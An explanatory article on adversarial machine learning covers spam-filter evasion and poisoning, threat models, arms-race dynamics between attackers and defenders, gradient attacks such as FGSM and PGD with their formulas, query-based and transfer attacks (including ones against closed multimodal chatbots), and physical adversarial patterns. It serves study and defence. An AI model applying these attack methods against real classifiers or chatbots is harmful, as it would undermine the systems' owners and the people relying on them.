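# Research on defeating AI systems, and whether attack and defence drive each other forward

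## What is research into making AI systems fail?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make AI systems fail, and how designers can stop them. The systems include spam filters, malware detectors, face recognition, the vision software of self-driving cars and, more recently, chatbots and image generators. The field has its own workshops and textbooks, and Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out its official vocabulary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* for NIST, the American standards agency. Much of the early work was on spam filters, which are still the easiest example for understanding the field.

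### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several categories. A spam filter, for example, classifies each message as spam or as legitimate mail, which filter developers call ham. It learns the difference from messages the user has marked as spam or ham, so nobody has to write down what spam looks like.

*Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes the common type of spam filter, the Bayesian filter. It counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the counts for all the words in a new message into one probability that the message is spam. Suppose "mortgage" appears in 20 of every 100 spam messages and in 1 of every 100 legitimate ones. Its presence then multiplies the odds of spam by 20. A colleague's surname might show the reverse pattern and divide the odds by 20, so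 a message with both words has the same odds as one with neither.

An image classifier takes in pixel values and passes them through a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) explain in *SoK* that training adjusts those parameters to shrink the gap between the model's outputs and the correct labels. Developers then measure accuracy, the share of correct answers, on examples they kept out of training.

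Both kinds of classifier depend on an assumption about where their inputs come from. Machine learning has traditionally assumed that the environment is "benign", both while a model learns and while people use it (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018, *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*). Under this assumption, the training examples and later inputs are drawn independently from the same probability distribution, so a mail filter's new messages will be of the same kind as those it learned from.

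An attacker breaks both parts of that assumption, as Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. The spammer writes messages to differ from the spam in the training set, so the mail is no longer of the same sort. The messages are also no longer independent, because a spammer who finds one that gets through can send it a million times. A filter that errs on 1% of ordinary mail may then get every message in that campaign wrong.

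High accuracy protects a model from attack less than it seems to. Papernot and colleagues explain that the theory behind this kind of learning guarantees a low *average* error, with each input weighted by how often it occurs. Inputs that almost never occur therefore have almost no effect on the average. A model can get a perfect test score and still be wrong about most of these rare inputs, which does no harm until somebody deliberately looks for them.

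### Evasion, poisoning and threat models

An evasion attack changes the input to a finished model. A spammer, for example, changes the message to get it past the filter. The programmer Paul Graham, whose work made Bayesian filters popular, noted in *So Far, So Good* that there are only two ways to do this: "add more good tokens, or use fewer bad ones". (A token is a word or similar piece of text.) So spammers misspelled words typical of spam and pasted in passages from books. According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), from 2005 they also put the whole message inside an attached image, which a text filter could not process.

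Data poisoning alters the data a model learns from. An attacker can do this without breaking in if a spam filter retrains on incoming mail, because spammers write some of that mail. They can send spam full of ordinary English words. Once the user marks it as spam, the filter treats those words as evidence of spam and starts sending legitimate mail to the junk folder. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the open-source filter POPFile, reviewed the early results in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). In one pair of tests by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, such messages cut a filter's precision, the share of messages marked as spam that were spam, from 84% to 67% and from 94% to 84%. According to the abstract of a 2008 paper, which Mason (2008) forwarded to a developers' mailing list, an attacker who controls 1% of the training messages can make the SpamBayes filter useless. Mason added that he had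 not seen spammers using such attacks.

Graham-Cumming's own poisoning experiment suggests one reason why they might not bother. He sent a filter spam messages that each contained a single random eight-letter word. Each new word slightly diluted the spam probability of every other word. With 341,700 of these messages, a hundred for each real spam in his collection, the share of real spam that the filter caught fell from 99.80% to under 97%. That is 101 delivered messages out of 3,417. The attack works, and no spammer would pay for it. (Writers on spam in those years often said "poisoning" for any message stuffed with innocent words, including ones that only had to slip through once. In current usage that is evasion.)

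Whether a system counts as secure depends on the attacker being considered. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Biggio and Roli sort attackers' goals into three kinds. A spammer, for example, may want to get one advertisement through while the filter otherwise works normally, to cause so many errors that the owner turns the filter off, or to extract private information, such as what the owner's mail is about.

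At one extreme, an attacker has white-box access and knows all of the model's internals, which for a spam filter means the complete table of words and their probabilities. At the other, he has black-box access and can only send messages and see what happens to them. Goodfellow complains that researchers use "black box" for quite different degrees of access, and Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker starts with no knowledge of the target. A spammer who has never seen a particular filter still knows that it sorts email, and that it probably uses the words to do so. He can also train his own filter on similar mail, write a message that beats it, and send that message to the real target. When an attack made for one model succeeds against a different one, researchers call it transfer.

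What an attacker can change depends on what the attack has to accomplish. A spam message has to remain readable to sell anything, and malware has to run after its author has disguised it. These limits differ so much between fields that we can learn little about cameras from a result about email until somebody has checked which changes are possible with cameras.

### From junk mail to image recognition

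Spammers were attacking learning systems before researchers studied such attacks. In January 2003, Graham-Cumming told an audience in the slides of *The Spammer's Compendium* (2003) that spammers seemed to have noticed programs like his POPFile and begun to respond. A year later, at a spam conference at MIT, he presented two attacks on POPFile.

One attack added random words to a short spam message, and the filter let through only 0.04% of the altered messages. In the other, Graham-Cumming gave the attacker feedback by putting a web bug in each message. This is a remote image that reports back when the recipient's mail program loads it, so the sender could tell which messages had arrived. He used those reports to train a second Bayesian filter on the added words. After 10,000 messages to a single user, the second filter had identified a small set of words that would get spam past the first.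 The words included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", which puzzled readers of a Python mailing list in a thread called *spam classification breaker*. One reader guessed that Graham-Cumming had once been to a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the hotel.

This was evasion with black-box access, and it had most of the features of later work, including the use of one model to attack another and a large number of queries. The obvious remedy was to stop the mail program from loading remote images, so that the attacker learns nothing. Graham-Cumming himself called the attack impractical.

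Biggio and Roli date the academic field to the same year, 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues analysed how a few well-chosen word changes defeat a linear filter, one that adds up a fixed weight for each word. Lowd and Meek analysed the same problem soon afterwards. Many researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers, which respond to combinations of features, would hold up better. A test by Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov seemed to support this. They attacked a nonlinear detector they had built for malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files.

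According to Biggio and Roli, the attack suited linear classifiers and had never seriously tested a nonlinear one. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, supplied a better test. Their method calculates which change to a file lowers the malware score fastest, makes that change, and repeats. In their PDF experiment, the classifier counted keywords in the file's structure, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal tends to corrupt the file. Against a linear classifier, 5 to 10 additions were nearly always enough. An attacker without access to the model, who trained a stand-in on just 100 files, did only slightly worse. Neural networks at first looked much harder to evade, but this was because their scores were so flat in places that the calculation couldn't find a change that lowered them. Steering the search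 towards features of legitimate files helped to get round this. Šrndić and Laskov, who co-wrote the paper, later used its method to defeat PDF detectors of the kind they had thought robust.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, arrived at nearly the same calculation in the same year, though they were not thinking about attackers. They wanted to see what an image network had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to a picture that would change its label. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected the background or the shape of the object to change visibly. Instead, the altered pictures looked the same as the originals to people, but the network labelled them wrongly. Pictures made to fool one network often fooled others. The group called these pictures adversarial examples, a term that now covers any input deliberately altered to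 make a model get it wrong, however visible the alteration.

Timing explains some of the attention that followed. Goodfellow recalls that until about 2013, image classifiers made so many mistakes that nobody was interested in one more. Then they began to match people on several standard tests, and it became puzzling that a system that could name a thousand kinds of object failed when an image was changed too slightly for people to see. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on the subject in the two years before their survey. Theorists are still studying it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts from the same observation and illustrates it with an image of a panda.

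### Four reasons to attack an AI system

This history already shows two motives for attacking AI systems. One is to test a system in order to repair it. Graham-Cumming attacked a filter that he had written and wanted to improve. Biggio and colleagues describe a procedure with the same aim: finding the weakness before an adversary does, measuring the damage, then devising a countermeasure.

Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand how sensitive networks are, so they looked for the smallest change that flips the answer. Biggio and Roli argue that a real attacker would instead make every change available and aim for a confident wrong answer, since a message that only just passes will fail as soon as the owner tightens the threshold. They list the belief that adversarial examples must involve tiny changes among the field's main misconceptions. Goodfellow calls the contest over small changes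 to pictures, which occupied most researchers in 2018, a toy game that is good for basic research because it is clear and hard, but irrelevant to most practical security.

A third group doesn't own the systems and wants to *resist* being watched or copied by them. Designers sell glasses and clothing with patterns meant to confuse face recognition. In 2023 researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a tool that lets artists alter their pictures so that an image generator trained on them learns the wrong things.

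Another motive is to gain an *advantage* over somebody else. Spammers and malware authors have this motive, and Biggio and Roli attribute the growth of their methods to an underground economy that quickly turns a successful attack into money. An army would have a similar motive to use paint that made a drone's software classify a tank as a lorry.

One technique can serve all four. For example, a printed pattern can stop a camera system from detecting the person who wears it. The manufacturer's engineer can use it to test the next version of the system, and a scientist can use it to find out which parts of a figure the detector relies on. A demonstrator can wear it to a march, a burglar on his way to a warehouse, and a soldier near a guarded fence. Because they can all use the same pattern, examining it doesn't show which of them made it.

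The threat model may be more revealing. Goodfellow's example is a secure building with face recognition at the door. An intruder gets in only if the software mistakes him for a particular person who has permission to enter. The demonstrator's goal is easier to achieve, because the software can give any wrong name or none at all.

They differ most clearly in what they want to happen after the system fails. The engineer treats the failure as a fault to fix, and she is pleased when the pattern stops working. The scientist may not mind whether it keeps working once she can explain it. The demonstrator wants the failure itself and wants it to last, so he loses out when the engineer fixes it. The burglar and the soldier also need it to last, but only until they have achieved their goal.

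These people also read each other's work. Graham-Cumming ended his 2006 review by calling for more research into attacks, so that defenders would find them before spammers did. He published the review in a trade magazine, along with details of his own attack and two ways to block it.

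## What would it mean for attack and defence to drive each other forward?

In calling for more research into attacks, Graham-Cumming assumes that a published attack leads to a better filter. People who share this assumption usually call the contest between attackers and defenders an arms race. Biologists have defined the phrase more carefully. In *Arms races between and within species*, Dawkins and Krebs (1979) describe how an adaptation in one lineage, such as greater speed in a predator, changes what its prey need to survive. The prey adapt in turn, which changes what the predator needs. If this continues in both directions, the result may be a runaway escalation.

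An arms race may also have other outcomes. One lineage can drive the other to extinction, or reach its own best state and so keep the other from reaching its own. The two can also settle into an arrangement that suits both, as flowers and bees have done, or cycle indefinitely. Dawkins and Krebs add that the side under stronger pressure may out-evolve the other. They call this the life-dinner principle, because the rabbit runs for its life and the fox only for its dinner.

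For attacks on AI systems, it helps to separate four patterns:

- In mutual progress, both sides improve and attacks on current defences become harder. A spammer needs more skill, time or money to beat this year's filters than he needed to beat the filters of five years ago.
- On a treadmill, both sides keep changing, but attacks on current defences stay as easy as before.
- One side wins when the other can no longer answer at a price it is willing to pay. Spammers give up on a mail service, or a company withdraws a product that it can't protect.
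- The race ends when somebody changes the terms of the contest. Engineers may redesign the system, as when mail programs stop loading remote images and Graham-Cumming's web bugs no longer tell the spammer anything. Mathematicians may prove a guarantee, which settles the matter for the attacks that it covers and leaves attackers free to try others. A law may make a successful attack too risky to be worth the reward.

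Success rates over time don't show which of these is happening. Suppose that filters caught 95% of spam ten years ago and catch 95% today. Both sides may have stayed the same, or both may have improved a great deal. Even a rise to 98% wouldn't show that the filters had improved, since the spammers may have become careless. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) describes the same difficulty with simulated robots that evolve as predators and prey. Biologists associate it with the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is.

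Simione and Nolfi also explain how two sides can keep improving against each other without making overall progress. Suppose one side uses strategy A, which beats the other side's strategy B. The other side switches to C, which beats A, and the first side answers with D, which beats C. If B beats D, the other side goes back to B and the first goes back to A. Both are then where they started, even though each switch beat the opponent's current strategy. According to Simione and Nolfi, such cycles had been the most common result of experiments in this line of research.

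### Running old attacks against new defences

Biologists can get round this problem by freezing samples. Koskella and Parr (2015), in *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere*, studied bacteria that live inside leaves and the viruses, called phages, that kill them. They collected leaves from eight trees each month from June to September and froze them. Then they exposed 768 samples of September bacteria to phages from all four months. The bacteria resisted phages from earlier months better than phages from September, regardless of how much earlier the phages were collected.

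In earlier work on the same system, by contrast, September phages were best at infecting bacteria from the recent past and worse against those from months before. The phages seem to have lost old abilities as they gained new ones, while the bacteria kept their old ones. A researcher who tested each month's phages only on that month's bacteria could have missed both changes. According to *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales*, researchers can distinguish steady escalation from this kind of fluctuation only by testing against several points in the past.

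AI researchers don't need a freezer, because they can keep copies of old models and old attack programs. The equivalent test is to run old and new attacks against old and new defences, and to record both the success rate and the cost. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| | Cost per attempt | Success against the old defence | Success against the new defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old attack | €1 | 90% | 10% |
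| New attack, on a treadmill | €1 | 90% | 90% |
| New attack, with mutual progress | €10 | 95% | 50% |

Suppose a new defence really does cut an attacker's success rate from 90% to 10%. If the attacker can change his method and get back to 90% for the same money, attack and defence are on a treadmill. If the new attack costs him ten times as much and fails half the time, they are making mutual progress.

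The column for the old defence is useful even though nobody runs that defence any more, because it shows whether the new attack is better than the old one or only different. If the treadmill attack had succeeded just 20% of the time against the old defence, the defender could go back to that defence, the attacker could go back to the old attack, and they would be in a cycle like Simione and Nolfi's. If an attack scores 90% in both columns, the attacker has learned something, but the defender is no safer.

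A fair comparison of costs is between the cheapest attack that works now and the cheapest that worked before, whether the money goes on computing, queries to the model or skilled labour. If the attacker can retry freely and each attempt has an independent chance of success, he will keep using the old attack instead of the new €10 attack. The old attack now gets through one time in ten, so each success costs him about €10 on average, against €20 with the new method. Before the new defence, a success cost about €1.11. If the defence always stops the same 90% of inputs, however, retrying doesn't help and he needs the more expensive attack.

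The attacker should also have the same access to the model in every cell of the table. The defence's error rate on ordinary inputs should not rise, because a filter can stop every attack by blocking all mail. The new attack has to be a serious attempt to defeat the defence. The PDF detector in the last chapter seemed safe only because nobody had yet tried this. Testing against one opponent is not enough. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, found that programs evolved to beat a single rival in a computer game each beat only about 28% of programs written by people.

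With more rounds, the same table can show one side winning. The resources needed for a successful attack either rise above what it is worth to the attacker or fall to almost nothing and stay there. The table is less useful when a redesign or a law has ended the race. If no new attacks appear, they may have become impossible, or people may have stopped wanting to make them. We have to look at what else changed to tell which.

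### Why the order of moves matters

An attack's success rate depends on whether the attacker or the defender chose last, as well as on which of them is better. Suppose a spammer can either add innocent words or put his text in an image, and the filter's owner can prepare for only one of these tricks. An attack succeeds 10% of the time if the owner prepared for it and 90% if he didn't.

| | Owner prepares for added words | Owner prepares for images |
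|---|---|---|
| Spammer adds words | 10% | 90% |
| Spammer uses an image | 90% | 10% |

If the spammer sees the defence before choosing, he uses the trick it doesn't cover and succeeds 90% of the time. If the owner sees the attack first, he prepares for it and the spammer succeeds 10% of the time. If neither sees the other's choice and both toss a coin, the defence matches the attack half the time and the spammer succeeds 50% of the time. Neither can do better by choosing any other way. For example, if the owner prepared for added words 60% of the time, the spammer would always use images and succeed 58% of the time.

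Write *S(a, d)* for the success rate of attack *a* against defence *d*. The attacker wants it high and the defender wants it low. In every game of this kind,

$$\max_a \min_d S(a,d) \;\le\; \min_d \max_a S(a,d).$$

On the left, the attacker chooses first and the defender responds, which gives 10% in the example. On the right, the defender chooses first, which gives 90%. This is the minimax inequality, and it means that choosing second never hurts. It holds because, for any attack *a* and any defence *d*, the defender's best response to *a* is at least as good for him as *d*, and the attacker's best response to *d* is at least as good for him as *a*, so *S(a, d)* lies between the values that these two responses give. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two sides are equal in games with a finite number of choices if both players may randomise. In the example, both then equal 50%.

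Without the coins, this game is a treadmill. If the players take turns, the success rate alternates between 90% and 10% for as long as they play. If each player published a paper after each of his moves, the attack papers would correctly report 90% and the defence papers 10%. The cross-time test would reveal the lack of progress, because an attack from two rounds ago would work again on the newest defence.

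*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) works through a version with an actual classifier. Half of the examples belong to one class and lie at 0 on a line. The other half belong to a second class and are split equally between −1 and +1. The attacker can move any example by up to one unit. A classifier with a single cut-off can separate the examples at 0 from only one of the outer groups, so it misclassifies a quarter of all examples even when nobody attacks. An attacker who knows the cut-off can make it misclassify every example.

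Now suppose the defender tosses a coin to choose between a cut-off on the left and one on the right. The attacker has to push the examples at 0 left or right without knowing which cut-off he will face, and the error rate falls to 75%. If he always pushes them to the right and the defender finds out, the defender can choose the left cut-off and reduce the error rate to 50%. The attacker can prevent this by also tossing a coin, which keeps the error rate at 75%. Meunier and colleagues prove that the gap between moving first and moving second also disappears for a much wider range of classifiers once both sides randomise.

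In practice, which side moves first varies between fields. A company that sells a camera with fixed software moves first, and attackers can then study the camera for years. The owner of an online filter, by contrast, can retrain it every night. A person who alters a photograph before posting it also moves first, since whoever builds next year's model can study the alteration.

### Spam filtering as a game

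Biggio and Roli begin their history of the academic field with *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), which treats classification as a game in which each player has costs and rewards. Each word the spammer changes has a cost, and each message that gets through earns him something. The filter's penalty for blocking a real message is 10 to 1,000 times its penalty for missing spam. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that will get his message past the filter, and makes them only if they cost less than the message will earn. A law that raises his costs or lowers his earnings can therefore stop him, even if the filter gets no better.

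Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for the spammer's reasoning. When a message looks innocent, the filter identifies which spam messages the spammer could have turned into it. It adds up the probabilities of those messages and compares the total with the probability that an honest person wrote the message.

Dalvi and colleagues tested their new filter on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. With the lowest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, an ordinary Bayesian filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the new filter missed 93. The new filter also blocked no legitimate mail, where the ordinary filter had blocked two messages. They explain that a clever spammer would rarely send undisguised spam, so a message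 that looks openly like spam is more likely to be legitimate. The new filter did less well when the spammer replaced words with synonyms, missing 164 spam messages to the ordinary filter's 408.

These results assume that the defender moves last and knows exactly how the spammer thinks. They also assume that the spammer knows everything about the ordinary filter and believes it was not built to account for his attacks. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that an attacker with perfect knowledge of the filter is unrealistic, and studied how he could learn enough about it to attack it. Dalvi and colleagues had conceded that players would not know each other's costs in practice, though they thought rough guesses were plausible.

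Dalvi and colleagues also had the two sides play repeated rounds. In each round, the spammer trained an ordinary filter to imitate the current one and attacked the imitation. The filter's score never settled but alternated between two values. The spammer added the most innocent words to his spam, so they no longer counted as innocent. In the next round he left them out, so they became innocent again, and he went back to them. The new filter beat an ordinary one in every round, but the spammer never planned against it directly. The researchers left open what would happen if he did.

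### Reacting and anticipating

Biggio and Roli call a contest reactive when each side waits for the other. The attacker studies the system and finds a way in, then the designer studies the attack and blocks it. Their example is image spam. After spammers began putting their text in pictures, filter developers listed known spam images and used software that reads text from pictures. The spammers added random noise to confuse that software, and developers then trained classifiers on the images' visual features. Image spam declined, but spammers kept inventing other tricks.

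It is hard to say which of the four patterns this was, because nobody in this account tested the noisy images on the older filters or compared what each delivered message cost in 2005 and in 2008. The decline might mean that the defences worked, or that spammers had found a cheaper method.

Biggio and Roli instead recommend a proactive race, in which the designer repeatedly plays both attacker and defender before releasing the system. This gives them practice that a purely reactive designer doesn't get. The real attacker still acts after release, though, and may do something the designer didn't anticipate. Biggio and Roli accept that reacting to past attacks is sometimes more convenient and effective. For instance, defenders can set up decoy services to collect new spam and retrain on it often.

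They have a related doubt about Dalvi and colleagues' approach and the more elaborate games that followed it. They write that adversarial learning "is not a (board) game with well-defined rules", and that real attackers may not have the goals the model assigns them. They suggest watching what attackers do and correcting the model to match.

### Would the defence have appeared anyway?

Even if attack and defence both clearly improve, that doesn't prove that either caused the other's improvement. Faster computers and larger datasets help both. A company may also replace its model every year to make it more accurate, which forces attackers to adapt even if nobody at the company has read about their attacks. Koskella and Parr warn of a similar mistake in biology, where a parasite that is well suited to its local hosts may have adapted to hosts that already differed for other reasons.

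An attack drove a defence forward if, without the attack, the defence would have come later, been worse, or never existed. Citations are weak evidence for this, because designers who cite an attack and test their defence against it evidently used it, but might have found it themselves a month later.

Different groups sometimes seem to discover the same attack independently. Biggio and Roli list several methods, including attacks that use a stand-in model, that researchers on image networks discovered for themselves after others had used them against spam and malware detectors. (Biggio and Roli wrote some of the earlier papers, so they have an interest in who was first.) If several groups find an attack separately, keeping one paper secret would probably delay the defence rather than prevent it. But publishing an attack does not always improve later defences. A defence for neural networks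 called distillation failed against attacks that used stand-in models, although Biggio's group had already published the idea behind them.

The most direct test would be to stop one side from adapting and see whether the other keeps improving. In a simulation in *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025), progress on one side soon stalled once the other stopped adapting. Researchers can't stop spammers from adapting, but differences in when companies learn of an attack may allow a similar test. For example, a researcher might tell one company about an attack six months before publishing it. If that company's model becomes resistant during those months and its competitors' models don't, the warning is the likely reason.

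It would also help to know whether the improvement is specific to the attack. Koskella and Parr compared how September's bacteria coped with phages from their own tree and from neighbouring trees, and found that resistance had increased to both. If a model likewise becomes harder to fool with attacks its developers could not have known about, better general training may explain the change just as well as any published attack does. Engineers' dated notes on why they made each change could settle some cases, where companies will release them.

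It is easier to show that defences influence attacks than the reverse. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of a particular defence, so it could not exist without that defence. But the attack may not help anyone build a better defence, in which case new attacks and defences can keep appearing without defences improving.

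## How does an attack on a classifier work, and how can a defence answer it?

One of the main defences for image classifiers is to attack the model throughout its training and teach it the right answers. A better attack can then lead directly to a better model. Attack and defence both use the same calculation that developers use to train ordinary classifiers.

### Following the gradient

Training relies on a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the model is about an example. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. For a picture of a cat, the loss is about 0.1 if the model gives "cat" a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 if it gives only 1%.

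The gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A training program computes the gradient, moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with new examples.

An attacker with white-box access leaves the parameters alone and computes the slopes for the pixels instead. He then moves each pixel in the direction that *raises* the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step:

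$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Here *x* is the original image, *L* is the loss, and ε is the most that any pixel may change. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel moves up or down by the full ε. In one test on handwritten digits, ε was a quarter of the range from black to white, which leaves the digits easy for people to read. A type of network that got about 1% of ordinary digits wrong got 89.4% of the altered ones wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers.

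The one-step attack assumes that the slopes stay the same all the way from *x* to *x'*. In a deep network they change, so a stronger attack takes several small steps and computes the gradient again after each. This is projected gradient descent:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k))\big)$$

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to that limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tried both attacks on a network they had trained to resist them. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker change each value by up to 8 of its 255 levels. The network classified 56.1% of the images correctly under the one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps and 45.8%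 after twenty.

A search of this kind could easily miss the worst possible change. To find out how likely that was, Mądry and colleagues took five test images from each of two collections and restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each image. The searches ended at many different altered images, but the losses were all about the same. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their results don't rule out a rare, much worse change that the searches never came near.

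An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as "yield" for a stop sign, can use the same method to lower the loss for "yield". He can also work under a different limit, on how many pixels he changes. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* describes an attack that ranks the pixels by how much each matters to the label the attacker wants, then changes only the highest-ranked ones.

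### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose a classifier has 1,000 inputs. It multiplies each by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results. A positive total means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". One picture scores +2.

The attacker lowers every input with a positive weight by 0.03 and raises every input with a negative weight by 0.03. Each change lowers the score by only 0.003, but together they lower it by 3. The score is now −1, and the label changes to "dog".

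If he had instead randomly raised or lowered each input by 0.03, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.09. A model may therefore work well despite dust and camera noise and still be easy to attack. With only 10 inputs, the best attack of this size would have moved the score by just 0.03.

Changing each input by ε can shift a linear classifier's score by ε·*m*·*n*, where *n* is the number of inputs and *m* is the average size of the weights. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, this is why high-dimensional inputs such as images are so vulnerable. The more pixels an image has, the further the same small change to each one shifts the score, so an attacker can change the score a lot without visibly changing any pixel. On a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, their attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

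Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks behave almost linearly, and that designers build them this way because it makes them easier to train. Other researchers had suspected that extreme nonlinearity was the cause. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the linear explanation generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its main assumption and found that the path from a picture to its adversarial version crosses many regions, and that the network follows a different linear formula in each. The network therefore isn't strictly linear around the picture, but the one-step attack can still work if the slopes in those regions mostly point the same way.

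### Are adversarial examples errors?

In a rival account, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that pictures contain patterns that people can't see but that really do go with certain labels. For example, a faint texture might be more common in photographs of cats than of dogs. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so the classifier will use such a texture as readily as ears or a tail. But a tiny change to the pixels can replace that texture with one typical of dogs.

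In their main experiment, they altered each CIFAR-10 photograph slightly so that a standard network gave it a different label, chosen at random, and then treated that label as correct. A picture that anybody would take for a dog might now be labelled "cat", although almost nothing about it except the alteration suggested a cat. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the right labels.

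The new network got 63.3% right. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original photographs gave 95.3%. In a harsher version, all the pictures of one class got the same wrong label, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right. The alterations must have exploited more than faults peculiar to the first network, because the second network learned something from them about real photographs.

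Gabriel Goh found that traces of the visible features could leak into the random-label version, which may account for a little of the 63.3%. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that fragile features don't explain every adversarial example, since Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't use them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) makes the broader objection that these patterns, if truly useful, should also help models that learn in other ways, not only classifiers trained on labels.

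This account is compatible with the linear one. It explains why the model was sensitive to small changes, while the linear account explains how those changes can add up to a large effect.

A network usually represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it means that pushing the network towards one feature also disturbs others. A more recent proposal, from Gorton and Lewis (2025) in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, is that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, though they write that researchers still have no consensus. In toy models, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed how robust the model was, and that changing robustness changed superposition. In a realistic image network, they showed only that training for robustness changes superposition.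 *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is enough to make a model vulnerable, but that models can be vulnerable without it.

### Attacking a model from outside

An attacker who can't compute the gradient may be able to measure it. If an online service reports its scores, he can raise one input slightly, send the result, see how the score changes, and repeat this for each input. In the example with 1,000 inputs, 1,001 queries would give him every weight. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, so he would want to estimate the slopes from a sample instead. If the service reports only the label, he learns less from each query and needs more of them.

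Queries also work against some defences that seem to stop gradient attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that a defence may hide adversarial examples from a gradient search without removing them, much as flat scores did in the PDF experiment. An attacker who knows this can recover useful gradients through queries or a different loss. Carlini and colleagues therefore insist that anyone testing a defence use adaptive attacks.

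The other method is to develop the attack on a model the attacker owns, such as a spammer's own filter, and then use it on the target. All three accounts of adversarial examples can explain why attacks transfer this way: two models trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights, pick up the same fragile features, or pack their features together in similar ways.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether transfer depends on shared fragile features by training five types of network on the deliberately mislabelled pictures. The types that learned most from those pictures were also the ones that the original network's adversarial examples fooled most often. This result fits their explanation, although five types are not many.

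Transfer works less well when the two models learned differently. Mądry and colleagues attacked their resistant CIFAR-10 network with images made on a separately trained copy, and the network's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 64.2%. The same attack reduced accuracy to 50.0% when the images were made on the network itself. Images made on an ordinary network reduced it only to 86.0%.

Attackers can now use transfer against commercial chatbots that accept images. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), altered pictures succeeded 66.7% of the time on average against five closed models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. An attack counts as a success when the chatbot's description of the altered picture is close enough to a different picture that the attacker chose, so the success rate depends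 on the threshold for closeness. With a strict threshold, the best attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) succeeded only 3% to 15% of the time, against slightly older models from the same companies.

### Patterns that have to work on camera

Some digital attacks still work on a screenshot of the altered picture, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) showed with a reverse image search. Attacking with a printed object is harder, because the attacker doesn't control the pixels that reach the classifier. If the camera moves in the 1,000-input example and the picture shifts by one pixel, each of the attacker's changes is multiplied by the weight of a neighbouring input. If neighbouring weights have unrelated signs, the changes mostly cancel, as random ones would.

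Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by optimising the pattern over many views at once. Write *t* for one set of conditions, such as an angle, a distance and a level of light, and *t*(*x'*) for what the camera would then record. The attacker looks for the pattern *x'* that gives the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\log P(\text{target label} \mid t(x')) - \lambda \cdot d(t(x'),\, t(x))\big]$$

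The first term rewards patterns that the classifier gives the wanted label, on average over all the conditions. The second penalises patterns that look different from the original object, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. At each step, a program draws a few dozen random conditions, renders the object under each, and works backwards through the rendering to work out how to change each point on the object's surface.

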